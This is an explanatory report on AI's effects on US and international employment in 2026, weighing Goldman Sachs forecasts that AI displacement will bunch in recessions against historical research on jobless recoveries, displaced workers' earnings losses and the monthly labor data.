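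Jaimovich and Siu found that the great majority of the decline in middle-skill employment happened during recessions, and that recoveries were jobless only in those occupations. Lisa Kahn, an economist who has studied the same question, calls their evidence "suggestive" in her NBER research summary, *Changes in the Character of the Labor Market over the Business Cycle*. Gita Gopinath, then second in command at the International Monetary Fund, described the finding more boldly in her 2024 speech *Crisis Amplifier?*, saying that nearly 90% of "automation related" job losses since the mid-1980s had come in the first year of recessions. But Jaimovich and Siu measured changes in routine employment, which don't separate jobs lost to automation from jobs lost for other reasons.

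Their later work with Cortes complicates the idea that companies delay layoffs until a recession. It traced the long decline in routine jobs mainly to fewer people entering them, not to more layoffs. On this evidence, employers lay off routine workers in a recession much as they always have, but fewer of those workers return to routine jobs afterward. The chart would look the same under either explanation, but for someone watching AI, weak rehiring after the recession would be a better warning sign than a wave of layoffs at the start.

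Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for more direct evidence that companies reorganize in recessions. They used a database of nearly all US online job ads to compare cities hit hard by the 2007–2009 recession with cities hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit cities raised their skill requirements more, and the requirements were still higher at the end of 2015.

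Several findings count against the idea that employers raised their requirements simply because they had so many applicants. Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* reports that the requirements stayed high after local economies had recovered, mostly at companies that had raised them early on. Among publicly traded companies, those that raised their requirements most also increased their investment in equipment and other capital most. The effect was strongest in routine office work, where wages also rose relative to other jobs. Employers who were only taking advantage of desperate applicants would have had no reason to pay more.

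This is the best evidence that a recession can speed up the adoption of technology, because it follows individual companies and compares places within the same national economy. But it covers only one recession, which was unusually severe. Job advertisements also show how employers changed the jobs they were filling, but not how many old jobs they eliminated. A company that replaces two typists with one better-paid office manager and a company that retrains its typists could post similar advertisements.

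### Why companies might wait

Companies may wait to reorganize work until demand for their products is low, because the disruption then costs them less. Brad Hershbein gave this explanation on *WSW*, from the Michigan radio station WMUK. During a reorganization, staff have to learn the new system, some orders go out late, and managers spend their time on the change. Suppose a warehouse loses ten days of business as a result. In a boom, when it earns $100,000 a day, that costs $1 million. In a slump, when it earns $20,000 a day, it costs $200,000, and the long-term savings may be almost the same. *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2018) builds the same trade-off into a mathematical model of economic growth.

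Gopinath argued that profitable companies can afford to buy the new technology and still keep workers who have become less useful, but that they let those workers go when profits fall.

Managers also have personal reasons to delay. The political writer Richard Hanania listed eight reasons why a middle manager might keep employees whose reports an AI could write. Lichtenberg quotes several, including having people to boss around, having someone to share the blame and not wanting to feel like "a bad guy for cutting jobs". Hanania used the list to argue that AI will displace fewer people than its abilities suggest. A recession weakens most of these motives. When a company is losing money, its executives demand cuts from every department, and a manager can blame the economy. Remaining staff and the local newspaper are also less likely to object when other local employers are laying people off.

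Layoffs would bunch in recessions even if no manager ever chose to wait. Take an insurance company with 100 claims clerks and software that raises their output by 5%:

| Change in the number of claims | Clerks needed without the software | Clerks needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Up 5% | 105 | 100 |
| Down 5% | 95 | about 90 |

The software removes the need for about five clerks in either case. In the good year, the company hires nobody and everyone keeps their job, while in the bad year it lays off ten people instead of five. Hiring has been slow and layoffs low in 2026, as this example would predict if AI were already reducing the need for workers in a growing economy. But cautious employers might also hire slowly and lay off few people without any AI.

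A recession can also slow automation, because new technology costs money and companies usually cut investment when sales are uncertain and banks lend less. This may restrain AI less than it restrained factory machinery, since a company can rent AI software by the month. But cheap, easily installed software also weakens the first reason for waiting, because a company that can introduce AI without stopping work doesn't need to wait for a slump.

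### Recoveries outside the United States

If computers made recoveries jobless in the United States, they should have done the same in other rich countries, which also used them. Graetz and Michaels (2017) tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* with data on 28 industries in 17 countries from 1970 to 2011, a period that included 71 recoveries.

In the first two years of a recovery, US employment grew by more than 5% on average in the 1970s and 1980s, but by less than 1% in recoveries since the 1990s. Across the 17 countries, output also recovered more slowly after 1985, but the recovery in employment did not slow significantly.

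The two economists then looked at industries that depend heavily on routine tasks. These had sharper recessions and slower recoveries than other industries even before 1985, and the gap did not widen afterwards. The result was similar for industries where robots could do much of the work, and for workers with mid-level education. The United States was the only country where job recoveries in routine-intensive industries were noticeably slower after 1985.

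Graetz and Michaels offer two explanations for the US exception. American companies may have used information technology differently, since earlier research found that US multinationals got more productivity out of it than European ones did. Or US policies and institutions may be the cause. IZA's *Does modern technology slow down employment growth after recessions?* (2017) mentions weaker unions, which may have made it easier to replace workers in a recession, and longer unemployment benefits, which let people hold out for better pay. Mitman and Rabinovich, in *Do Unemployment Benefit Extensions Explain the Emergence of Jobless Recoveries?*, estimate that benefit extensions were an important reason for the slow recovery of employment, especially after the 2007–2009 recession.

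These findings weaken the theory of jobless recoveries more than they weaken Briggs's claim about timing. Graetz and Michaels asked whether recoveries had become slower, and routine jobs could still disappear mainly in recessions even in countries where total employment recovers well. Briggs's data also appear to be American, so they could be right even if the US is an exception, but they would then be a doubtful guide to other developed economies, for which Goldman also assumes a 15% uplift.

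### Other reasons why routine jobs fall in recessions

Routine jobs are common in industries that any recession hits hard. Most workers at builders and carmakers hold such jobs, and these companies cut staff when families short of money put off buying houses and cars. Foote and Ryan find in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle* that employment in middle-skill occupations has always risen and fallen more with the economy than employment in others, partly because these occupations are concentrated in such industries. Carpenters who lost work in 2008, for example, lost it because of the housing crash, not automation.

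The other drops in Briggs's chart have similar explanations. High interest rates hurt factories and construction in the early 1980s, when few offices had a personal computer. In 2020 the pandemic closed shops and offices.

Volatile industries can explain why routine jobs fall but not why they fail to come back. Automation could plausibly keep them down, as could competition from imports and the move of work to countries with lower wages. Hershbein and Kahn call the process routine-biased technological change, which the Upjohn Institute defines to include work that goes to "overseas labor" as well as to machines.

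A steady process could also produce Briggs's chart without any speeding up in recessions. Suppose automation removes one routine job in every 100 each year for ten years. A recession in the first two years takes away another four a year, and the recovery gives back one a year over the following eight:

| Period | Automation | Business cycle | Routine jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 (recession) | −2 | −8 | 90 |
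| Years 3–10 (expansion) | −8 | +8 | 90 |

The line drops by ten during the recession and then stays flat, just as in the chart. Four-fifths of the automation came after the recession, but the recovery hid it, so anyone who saw only the line would conclude that all of it happened during the recession. The numbers are invented, but they show why the chart alone cannot settle the question. Hershbein and Kahn's study is more persuasive because it found that skill requirements rose more in the cities with the worst recessions, which a steady national trend would not cause.

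### Whether the pattern applies to AI

AI can also do non-routine work, such as writing computer code or analyzing a contract, and professionals have so far had much safer jobs in recessions. Tasci found that employment in non-routine cognitive occupations barely dipped in past downturns and usually led the recovery. In an earlier version of their paper, however, Foote and Ryan found that recessions hurt workers at every skill level at about the same time, and that high-skill workers suffered particularly in the two most recent downturns they studied.

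Tasci fears that AI will end this protection. He warned in August 2025 that companies might adopt AI so quickly and widely in the next recession that they displace professionals on a large scale, and that these professionals could then face a jobless recovery like the one routine workers experienced. More people would be at risk than in the past because non-routine cognitive occupations have grown from about 30% of US employment in the early 1980s to nearly 45%, or about 74 million jobs.

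For the first time, people from these occupations made up a larger share of the unemployed than people from non-routine manual jobs, which he called an "ominous" early sign. But these occupations have grown from 30% to 45% of all workers, so they would supply more of the unemployed even if each worker's risk stayed the same. That makes the change weaker evidence than it sounds. His colleague Michael Feroli, JPMorgan's chief US economist, found little connection at the time between AI use and job growth outside a few technology industries, according to J.P. Morgan.

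The two banks disagree about who is most at risk. Tasci thought AI would add little to the danger for routine workers, but in Goldman's 2023 scores, office and administrative support, which is routine work, had the highest exposure of all. If Goldman is right, the historical pattern applies directly to a large share of the jobs that AI can do, and only has to be extended to cover professionals.

Extending this pattern from routine jobs to professional ones requires a guess about how employers will behave. Companies tend to keep their engineers and lawyers through a recession because good replacements are expensive to find and take years to learn the business. If AI lets the remaining lawyers handle the work of those who leave, companies have less reason to keep everyone. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the work of checking and supervising each task to grow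 as AI takes over its core. If he is right, companies that cut deeply would find that they still needed many of the people they had let go.

Hershbein and Kahn's results offer some indirect support for Tasci. The rise in skill requirements was strongest in routine occupations, but Hershbein told WMUK that it was widespread and reached some well-paid jobs and jobs that require a degree. The last severe recession therefore also changed what employers asked of applicants for professional jobs.

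### How AI layoffs could deepen a recession

More alarmingly, Briggs claims that AI could "amplify" the business cycle. A recession could lead companies to replace workers with AI. Those workers would then spend less, other companies would lose sales, and some of those companies would cut staff too.

A simple calculation shows how the loop adds up. Suppose a recession first costs one million jobs and every ten lost jobs cause three more through lower spending. Those three cause about one more, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 1.43 million. Now suppose that AI leads employers to cut 1.2 million jobs at first and to respond more strongly to lost sales, so that every ten lost jobs cause four more. The total becomes 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 2 million. Two modest changes have raised the losses by 40%. (All these numbers are hypothetical, since neither press account reports an estimate from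 Briggs of how much AI would deepen a recession.)

Gopinath also said that AI threatens a wider range of jobs than earlier technology did, and that many displaced workers would lack the skills for the remaining jobs and so stay unemployed for longer. Some would stop repaying their loans, which would hurt banks and make credit scarcer for everyone else. She also feared that AI trading systems would all sell at once when faced with events unlike their training data. She presented this as a risk, not a forecast. Professionals earn more than most workers and often have large mortgages, so laying them off could reduce spending and loan repayments more than laying off the same number of clerks.

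Other forces would weaken the loop. Companies that save on labor have higher profits or can lower their prices, and either can support spending. Unemployment benefits replace part of the lost pay. Central banks can cut interest rates, and Mericle and Mei had already raised the possibility in their note that weak job growth would keep rates lower. Gopinath worried that governments with high debts would have less room to help.

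Briggs measured how a weak economy changes the effect of technology on jobs. Those measurements don't show that the resulting job losses made past recessions worse, which would require an estimate of how much milder those recessions would have been without automation.

The cause of the recession would matter too. According to 赵, Goldman calculates that companies would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications to generate the profits that investors seem to expect. If a recession began because customers were disappointed with AI and investment in data centers collapsed, companies would have less reason to replace staff with it. A recession that began with an oil shock or high interest rates, while AI was working well, would be much closer to the kind Briggs has in mind.

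### What would confirm or refute the claim

Briggs predicts few layoffs during an expansion, but Hanania and Narayanan would expect the same if AI displaces few people at any time, so a low number cannot test the argument. The two views differ on what happens in a recession, when Briggs would expect AI layoffs to rise and Hanania and Narayanan would not.

If Briggs is right, occupations highly exposed to AI should lose more jobs in the next recession than they did in earlier ones of similar depth. Each occupation has to be compared with its own past, because some have always lost more jobs in recessions than others. He estimates that the worst-affected occupations would lose an extra 8% of their jobs over five years if national unemployment rose by two percentage points. Within an industry, companies that had adopted AI before the recession should also cut more of these jobs than companies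 that had not. Researchers could repeat Hershbein and Kahn's comparison of cities to see whether employers in the hardest-hit cities change their job advertisements most.

Economists could learn at least as much from the recovery. If companies hire back their customer service staff and junior programmers when sales return to normal, the recession caused the layoffs. Automation becomes the more likely explanation if those jobs stay empty for years after output recovers, although economists would still have to rule out work moving abroad.

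Large AI layoffs in a healthy economy would count against Briggs's view of the timing, though not against the 9% estimate. Goldman's position does not rule them out. In its outlook for 2027, the bank expects AI displacement to grow in later years, and the passages Lichtenberg quotes do not make this depend on a recession. Briggs also expects a gradual transition if the economy stays healthy, according to 赵. He would find it harder to explain a downturn in which employment in exposed occupations fell no further than usual and then recovered, provided that companies were by then using AI widely enough to have been able to replace workers with it.

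## October 2026: what happens to workers who are displaced

Briggs counts workers when they leave their jobs. Pierfrancesco Mei, who co-wrote Goldman's 2025 note on jobless growth, has studied what happens to displaced workers afterwards. In April 2026, Mei and colleague Jessica Rindels published a study of people who lost jobs to earlier technologies. On 29 October, a week after Briggs's note, Mei took a first look at people who had lost jobs exposed to AI. Both groups took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job, and the first group's pay was still behind ten years later.

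### Forty years of job loss

Mei and Rindels used the National Longitudinal Surveys, in which interviewers return to the same people many times over their lives. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that the sample had more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and the rest in the 1980s.

The two economists identified technology-displaced workers by occupation. For each decade since 1980, they picked out the occupations where technology had reduced employment most, then followed the people who lost jobs in them. A typist therefore counts as technology-displaced even if she lost her job because her employer went bankrupt.

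They compared these workers with people who had lost jobs in more stable occupations and with people who had never been displaced:

| Outcome for technology-displaced workers | Compared with other displaced workers | Compared with never-displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a job | About one month longer | Not applicable |
| Real pay on starting the new job | Down more than 3%, against almost no loss | Not reported |
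| Real earnings growth over ten years | 5 points less | Nearly 10 points less |

"Real" means after inflation. Suppose three people each earn $50,000. The first never loses a job and gets real raises totaling 20% over ten years, ending the decade on $60,000. The second is displaced from a stable occupation and ends on $57,500. The third is displaced by technology and ends the decade with a job that pays about $55,000, which is more than before but about $5,000 a year less than the first person earns.

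The lower pay was mainly due to what Mei and Rindels call occupational downgrading. In a passage quoted in *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'* (Sor, 2026), they explain that displaced workers tended to move into more routine jobs that relied less on analytical and social skills. Technology had probably also made these workers' old skills less valuable. For the next ten years, they were also more likely to become unemployed again.

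### Younger workers and retraining

Over the decade, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings as other workers displaced by technology. They changed occupations more readily and often moved into analytical jobs that computers made more productive. Mei and Rindels concluded that fears for new graduates did not fit the historical record.

People who lost a job to technology between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth than people who had never been displaced, largely because they bought homes later. They were also less likely to be married at any given age.

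Retraining seems to have helped. Among workers who took a vocational or technical program within three years of losing their jobs, real wages grew about two percentage points more over the decade, and the chance of becoming unemployed again was about ten points lower. The wage difference was only a fifth of the gap with never-displaced workers, so the programs were associated with a larger improvement in job security than in pay. Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, quotes the economists as explaining that retrained workers tended to move up into jobs with "higher abstract content", which were harder to automate.

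Those figures may overstate what retraining would do for a typical displaced worker. People chose whether to enroll, and those who did may have had more savings or ambition, in which case some would have recovered well without a course. The figures could also understate the benefit, because people who quickly found good jobs had little reason to retrain. Researchers could measure the effect of the training itself if a program allocated places by lottery.

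Moving up into analytical work may also protect people less from AI than it did from earlier computers.

### The first workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

For the October note, Mei used the Displaced Worker Supplement, a set of questions about what happened to people after they lost a job involuntarily in the previous three years. The government adds these questions to its monthly household survey every two years. Mei's sample covered more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025.

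Lichtenberg reports that workers from AI-exposed jobs were about ten percentage points more likely than other displaced workers to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work and were less likely to hold a second job alongside the new one. Mei described the effects as "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies.

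Lichtenberg's summary suggests that the new job is often exposed to AI as well, so some people could be displaced twice.

It is too early to blame AI for the longer searches. The survey counts people as displaced if they lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. None of these categories separates out job losses caused by AI. For example, a programmer whose employer overhired in 2021 could lose an AI-exposed job in 2023 and then search for months because other technology companies had stopped hiring.

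Lichtenberg describes the group as people displaced since 2025, but the latest survey took place in January 2026, so only those who lost their jobs at the very start of 2025 could have been out of work for a year. Either the group also includes people displaced in 2023 and 2024, or Mei projected the one-year result from shorter job searches.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 7.4 million people were displaced between 2023 and 2025 for any of the reasons the survey covers, or about 2.5 million a year. Briggs's 1.5 million a year would raise that annual figure by about 60% if all of those workers were additional.

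Among displaced workers who had held their old job for at least three years, the bureau found little difference between occupations in the share who found work again. By January 2026, 69% of those from sales and office jobs were working, compared with 65% from production and transport jobs. The sales and office group did slightly better even though Goldman's exposure scores are highest for office work. These categories are much broader than Mei's, though, and a worker who finds a job after nine months counts the same as one who finds it after two weeks.

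Age made a larger difference. The share back at work was 73% for people aged 25 to 54, 57% for those aged 55 to 64 and 39% for those 65 and over. Older workers are therefore less likely to be back at work, whatever the cause of their displacement. If Mei compared workers over 35 with displaced workers of every age, some of the older group's five-week delay is due to age rather than AI.

The survey also leaves out young people who never got a first job, so Mei's encouraging results for younger workers apply only to those who had already held a job.

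### Earlier research found larger losses

Economists studied the cost of losing a job long before AI, usually without asking whether technology was the cause. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used quarterly pay records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then left during a mass layoff. They defined a mass layoff as a fall of more than 30% from the firm's peak employment in the late 1970s.

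Six years later, these workers were earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old pay. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. The sample excluded anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so the loss came mostly from lower pay among people who were working. Even manufacturing workers who found a job in the same narrow industry earned 20% less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38% less.

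The workers' pay had started to slip about three years before they left, as their employers got into trouble. Comparing their new pay only with pay in their final year at the old job would have made the estimated loss nearly 50% smaller. The survey Mei used in October has this weakness because it covers the job people lost but not their earnings in the years before.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records for the whole country from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had been with an employer of at least 50 people for three years or more and lost their jobs in a mass layoff. They compared each man's earnings with those of similar men who stayed in their jobs:

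| Annual earnings loss | Displaced in an expansion | Displaced in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 39% |
| 10 to 20 years later | About 10% | 15–20% |

They then added up the losses over 20 years. Because money now is worth more than the same amount later, they reduced future losses by 5% a year:

total loss = *L*₁ + *L*₂ ÷ 1.05 + *L*₃ ÷ 1.05² + … + *L*₂₀ ÷ 1.05¹⁹

*L*₁ is the loss in the first year, *L*₂ the loss in the second, and so on. The total loss was 1.4 years of former pay for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years for those who lost them when it was above 8%.

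These losses are much larger than Goldman's 3% pay cut partly because Davis and von Wachter include periods with no earnings, while the 3% applies only to people who have found work. Long-serving employees of larger firms also have more to lose. In the latest government survey, only 3.3 million of the 7.4 million displaced workers had held their jobs for three years or more. Applying the older estimates to all of Briggs's 15 million would exaggerate their losses.

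The studies also seem to disagree about age. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the published version of the Pennsylvania study, found that losses depend only slightly on age, while Goldman found that younger workers lost half as much. But everyone in the Pennsylvania sample had worked for the same employer for at least six years. Young people usually have much less time in a job, and Goldman found that workers with less time in the lost job also did better. Younger workers' advantage may come from having fewer skills tied to one job, so a 30-year-old who has processed claims since leaving school might not share it.

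### Displacement in a recession

Briggs expects most AI job losses to come in recessions, when losing a job does the most harm. The April study found that in a recession, technology-displaced workers took roughly seven weeks longer to find a job than other displaced workers, about three weeks more than the gap at other times. A recession also widened the gap between the two groups by five percentage points in the risk of becoming unemployed again and by five points in the risk of leaving the labor force.

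In Davis and von Wachter's data, each additional point of national unemployment raised the earnings loss in the third year by about 2.2 percentage points of former pay. At that rate, a rise in unemployment from October's 4.2% to 6.2% would increase the loss from about 16% to about 21%. The relationship is loose, since unemployment explained only 22% of the year-to-year variation.

The people in Mei's first AI-exposed group lost their jobs while the economy was growing. If Briggs is right about the timing, later groups could do worse even if AI itself doesn't change their prospects.

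### Would they have earned less anyway?

Workers who lose their jobs differ from those who keep them, so a gap in pay between the two groups is not all due to job loss:

measured gap = harm from losing the job + gap that would have existed anyway

Economists call the second part *selection bias*. If an insurance company dismisses its nine slowest clerks, they would probably have received smaller raises than their colleagues anyway. Jacobson and colleagues reduced this problem by studying mass layoffs, in which a firm cuts so many people that it cannot be choosing only the weakest. They also compared each worker's pay with that person's earlier pay. In one version, they allowed for the possibility that it had already been growing more slowly, and the loss was even larger.

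Technology can also reduce pay throughout an occupation, which makes the effect of displacement harder to measure. Typists who kept their jobs may also have had poor raises once managers had word processors. If a displaced typist is compared with a nurse who was never displaced, the estimated effect of the layoff includes the falling value of typing. In the Pennsylvania study, the estimated loss fell by about 20% when displaced workers were compared with people who stayed at the same shrinking firms, because those who stayed had fallen behind too. Comparing displaced typists with typists who kept their jobs would show the effect of displacement more clearly, but the press accounts of Goldman's study mention only the two broader groups.

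The never-displaced group also raises the estimate because its members have unusually steady careers. Many workers who keep their jobs in one round of layoffs lose a job later, so a typist who kept the job in 1990 could not have counted on doing as well as that group.

Comparing technology-displaced workers with other displaced workers avoids some of these problems, since everyone in both groups has lost a job. The five-point gap is therefore a better measure of the added effect of losing a job to technology. It could understate that effect, because Mei and Rindels's method puts some ordinary layoffs in the technology group.

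### What the unemployment rate leaves out

Briggs's forecast that unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point could be correct even if displaced workers lose a great deal of pay. Someone who finds a lower-paying job after six months no longer counts as unemployed but still earns less for years.

A rough calculation, not Goldman's, compares the two. Suppose AI displaces 1.5 million people a year for ten years and each needs six months to find work. Suppose also that each person's pay falls one percentage point further behind every year, stops at ten points and stays there. The last column converts the missing pay into full salaries at the workers' old jobs and ignores retirement:

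| Years after displacement begins | People displaced so far | Extra unemployed | Missing pay, in full salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 million | 750,000 | 225,000 |
| 10 | 15 million | 750,000 | 825,000 |
| 20 | 15 million | None | 1.5 million |

By the tenth year, lower pay costs these workers about as much as unemployment does. By the twentieth, unemployment has been back to normal for almost a decade, and the loss from lower pay has nearly doubled. If half of the ten-point gap would have existed anyway, the figures in the last column are half as large, but they still grow after unemployment has recovered.

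If these workers earned average wages, even 1.5 million salaries would be only about 0.9% of all US pay, far less than the economy would gain from a 15% rise in productivity. The country could in principle compensate every displaced worker and still be richer. Without compensation, one worker in 11 would bear the loss, and much of the gain would go to other people.

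## April to December 2026: what the employment data show

Few of these losses had happened by December 2026. Goldman's estimates of AI's effect on US employment that year ranged from about 10,000 to 16,000 jobs a month, in a country with more than 160 million workers. The effect was visible mainly in call centers, a few other industries and the hiring of young people for office jobs.

### Goldman's monthly estimates

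Elsie Peng, an economist at the bank, published the figure of 16,000 in April. She scored each occupation on how easily AI can replace its workers and on how much AI can assist them in work that still needs human judgment. The second score draws on an index by economists at the International Monetary Fund. According to Goldman Sachs, telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors are most at risk of replacement, while AI is most likely to assist workers such as judges and construction managers.

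Peng then used a regression, a statistical comparison across many occupations, to estimate how employment varied with the scores. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, gives the result for the previous year:

25,000 jobs a month lost where AI replaces workers − 9,000 gained where it assists them = 16,000 lost

Peng used a regression to infer the figure of 25,000 lost jobs from slower growth in the occupations that AI can most easily replace, not from a count of people who lost their jobs. The figure therefore includes posts that employers never filled. It may also include losses with other causes, for example if companies moved telephone work to cheaper countries in the same year.

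Over 12 months, 16,000 jobs a month add up to 192,000, or 0.1% of the labor force. This matches Peng's estimate that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. She thought the true effect was smaller, because her method mostly left out the workers who build data centers and the extra demand when AI makes products cheaper.

The 11,000 figure comes from a different publication, the AI Adoption Tracker, which Briggs and Sarah Dong update regularly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, presents it as an improvement on April's 16,000 and credits data center construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. But he describes the 11,000 as losses in "AI-affected industries", which would not normally include construction. If the 11,000 already includes the construction gains, the other industries were losing about 20,000 jobs a month; if it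 doesn't, the net loss including construction was only about 2,000.

According to 赵, Goldman estimated in October that job growth in the most exposed industries had been about 10,000 below its long-term trend over the previous three months. Hiring for AI-related construction made up for most of the shortfall. 赵 does not make clear whether the 10,000 is a monthly average or the total for the three months, which would be about 3,300 a month.

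| | April | Late May | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 16,000 a month | 11,000 a month | 10,000, probably a month |
| What Goldman compared | Occupations with different scores | Not reported | Exposed industries with their own trend |
| Period | Previous year | Not reported | Previous three months |
| Construction hiring | Mostly left out | Unclear | Left out, but offsets most of the loss |

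The three numbers are rough measurements of similar size, so they don't show that AI's effect shrank by a third between April and October. They also measure net changes in employment, so they can't be compared directly with Briggs's 9%, which counts every worker who leaves.

A loss of this size matters more when the economy is creating few jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported average growth of 48,000 jobs a month over the year before October. If Peng's estimate still held, job growth would have been about a third higher without AI.

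### Construction jobs against layoffs

In late May, Goldman estimated that construction jobs linked to data centers had risen by 212,000 since 2022. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 319,000 by December, according to the latest tracker. The increase since May averages about 18,000 jobs a month, twice the pace the bank reported then.

Some of Goldman's figure may not be new hiring. It measures how much more these jobs have grown than construction jobs in general, so it also rises when other builders cut staff. Construction as a whole added only about 30,000 jobs from August to October.

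Lichtenberg compares the 319,000 construction jobs with the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023. He warns that the two figures aren't comparable, but still concludes that AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far has come from building the hardware. The comparison favors construction because the layoff count omits jobs that companies left unfilled. Peng estimates that replacement eliminated about 300,000 jobs in a single year, nearly as many as construction gained in four years.

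The construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group, expects the data center boom to create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only about 697,000 permanent ones.

### Call centers and junior staff in several countries

In August, Goldman's economists looked for the same effects abroad. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) reports that job openings had grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in industries that AI could automate, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States. Employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting had fallen well below trend. Call center employment had fallen furthest, to 39% below trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany.

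"Below trend" compares employment with what it would have been if earlier growth or decline had continued. Suppose a country had 100,000 call center workers in 2022 and the number had been growing by 2% a year. Four years later, the trend would be about 108,000 workers, and employment 39% below trend would be about 66,000. If the number had been shrinking by 5% a year, employment 39% below trend would be about 50,000. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on which earlier years the economists used for the trend. Still, no reasonable choice would make a 39% gap disappear, and similar gaps in three countries make a purely American cause unlikely.

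The damage was much harder to find in broader sectors. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that employment in information and communications, which includes many of these industries, was still near or above its long-term trend everywhere except the United States.

The economists also compared more than 800 occupations. City AM, a London business newspaper, reports that each ten percentage points of exposure reduced an occupation's annual growth by 0.1 percentage points in the United States, France and Canada. For entry-level workers, the effect was more than 0.2 points in the United States and more than 0.6 in Australia. At the US rates, an occupation with 100,000 workers and 40% exposure would have about 400 fewer jobs after a year than one of the same size with no exposure, or more than 800 fewer if all its workers were entry-level.

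Peng had found a similar pattern in April. In the occupations AI can most easily replace, unemployment among workers under 30 had risen sharply relative to those aged 31 to 50, and the pay gap between the two groups had widened.

The slowdown's starting date is hard to explain by AI alone. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it can't have caused a slowdown that began in the summer or early autumn of that year. Central banks were raising interest rates at the time, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back.

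### Adoption and unemployment across industries

Goldman also compares industries by how many of their businesses use AI. In March, Fortune reported that the bank had found only a small, statistically insignificant link between AI adoption and the labor market, meaning chance could easily have produced it. By October, according to 赵, service industries with more AI use had significantly higher unemployment. They also had slightly weaker job growth, but that link was still not significant. In December, the bank called the relationship significant for both unemployment and job growth outside manufacturing.

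Slow hiring alone could produce the link, even with the very low number of layoffs, because unemployment also rises when job searches take longer.

A significant correlation also doesn't establish causation. Computing and publishing companies are among the heaviest users of AI, but they were also among the employers that overhired in 2021 and 2022, so their staff would have had a hard few years even without AI. To separate the two explanations, economists could check whether unemployment rose after each industry adopted AI, and whether it rose most where adoption was fastest. The press accounts describe only a comparison between industries, not this test.

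Such patterns can change quickly. In the May tracker, the unemployment rate for young technology workers had just moved back into line with the rate for all technology workers, but by December it was higher than that rate again.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Dong's count of AI layoffs has fallen as adoption has risen. Companies attributed about 21,900 layoffs to AI in April 2026, the most in any month since her count began in 2023, and about 1,200 in October.

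The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps its own count of announced job cuts, recorded an even steeper fall. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, and for 1,265 in October, a drop of 97%. More businesses had started to use AI in between, and the software had improved, so the drop suggests that employers' explanations are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs.

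Public mood may explain part of the decline. 赵 writes that fear of AI replacing workers peaked in the spring and that news coverage of AI job losses later fell to its level at the start of the year. Employers may therefore have had more to gain from citing AI in May than in the autumn. A few large companies can also dominate the count in any one month.

Even an employer that truthfully attributes layoffs to AI may not have replaced the workers with it. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, pointed out in April that companies may be spending a worker's salary on AI whether or not AI can do the worker's job. For example, a software company might dismiss 500 salespeople to pay for computing power, then hire again once its spending falls. Those salespeople would not be displaced in Briggs's sense, because AI has not taken over their work or removed the need for them.

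The count is also small compared with ordinary layoffs. October's 1,200 would be fewer than one in a thousand of September's 1.6 million total layoffs, and May's record would be about one in 40.

In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Dong describes AI's effect on the labor market as "increasingly visible in recent months", although announced AI layoffs had almost stopped. She points to weak employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Employment figures are better evidence than layoff announcements because they also reflect jobs that employers left unfilled after workers departed. Wilkins is more doubtful that automation is responsible, partly because evidence of productivity gains from AI at work is still scarce.

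### The November outlook and its skeptics

In their outlook for 2027, quoted by Lichtenberg, Goldman's economists forecast one more year of a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which employers hire and dismiss few people. They recalled that 2026 had begun with fears of an AI-driven wave of layoffs, "but the layoff rate instead remained historically low". They expect AI displacement to have a larger effect after 2027. They also forecast economic growth of 2.4% in 2027 and no recession.

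In September 2026, employers hired the equivalent of 3.4% of their workforce and laid off 1%. In the four weeks to 7 November, an average of 195,000 people a week made a first claim for unemployment benefits, which Goldman called the lowest average since the series began.

Lichtenberg contrasts the outlook with the views of people who doubt that a wave of displacement is coming. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", one that spreads gradually and leaves people with plenty to do. Narayanan expects checking and supervision to grow, and he expects AI to change office work as cranes changed construction, where workers still have jobs but no longer carry the steel themselves.

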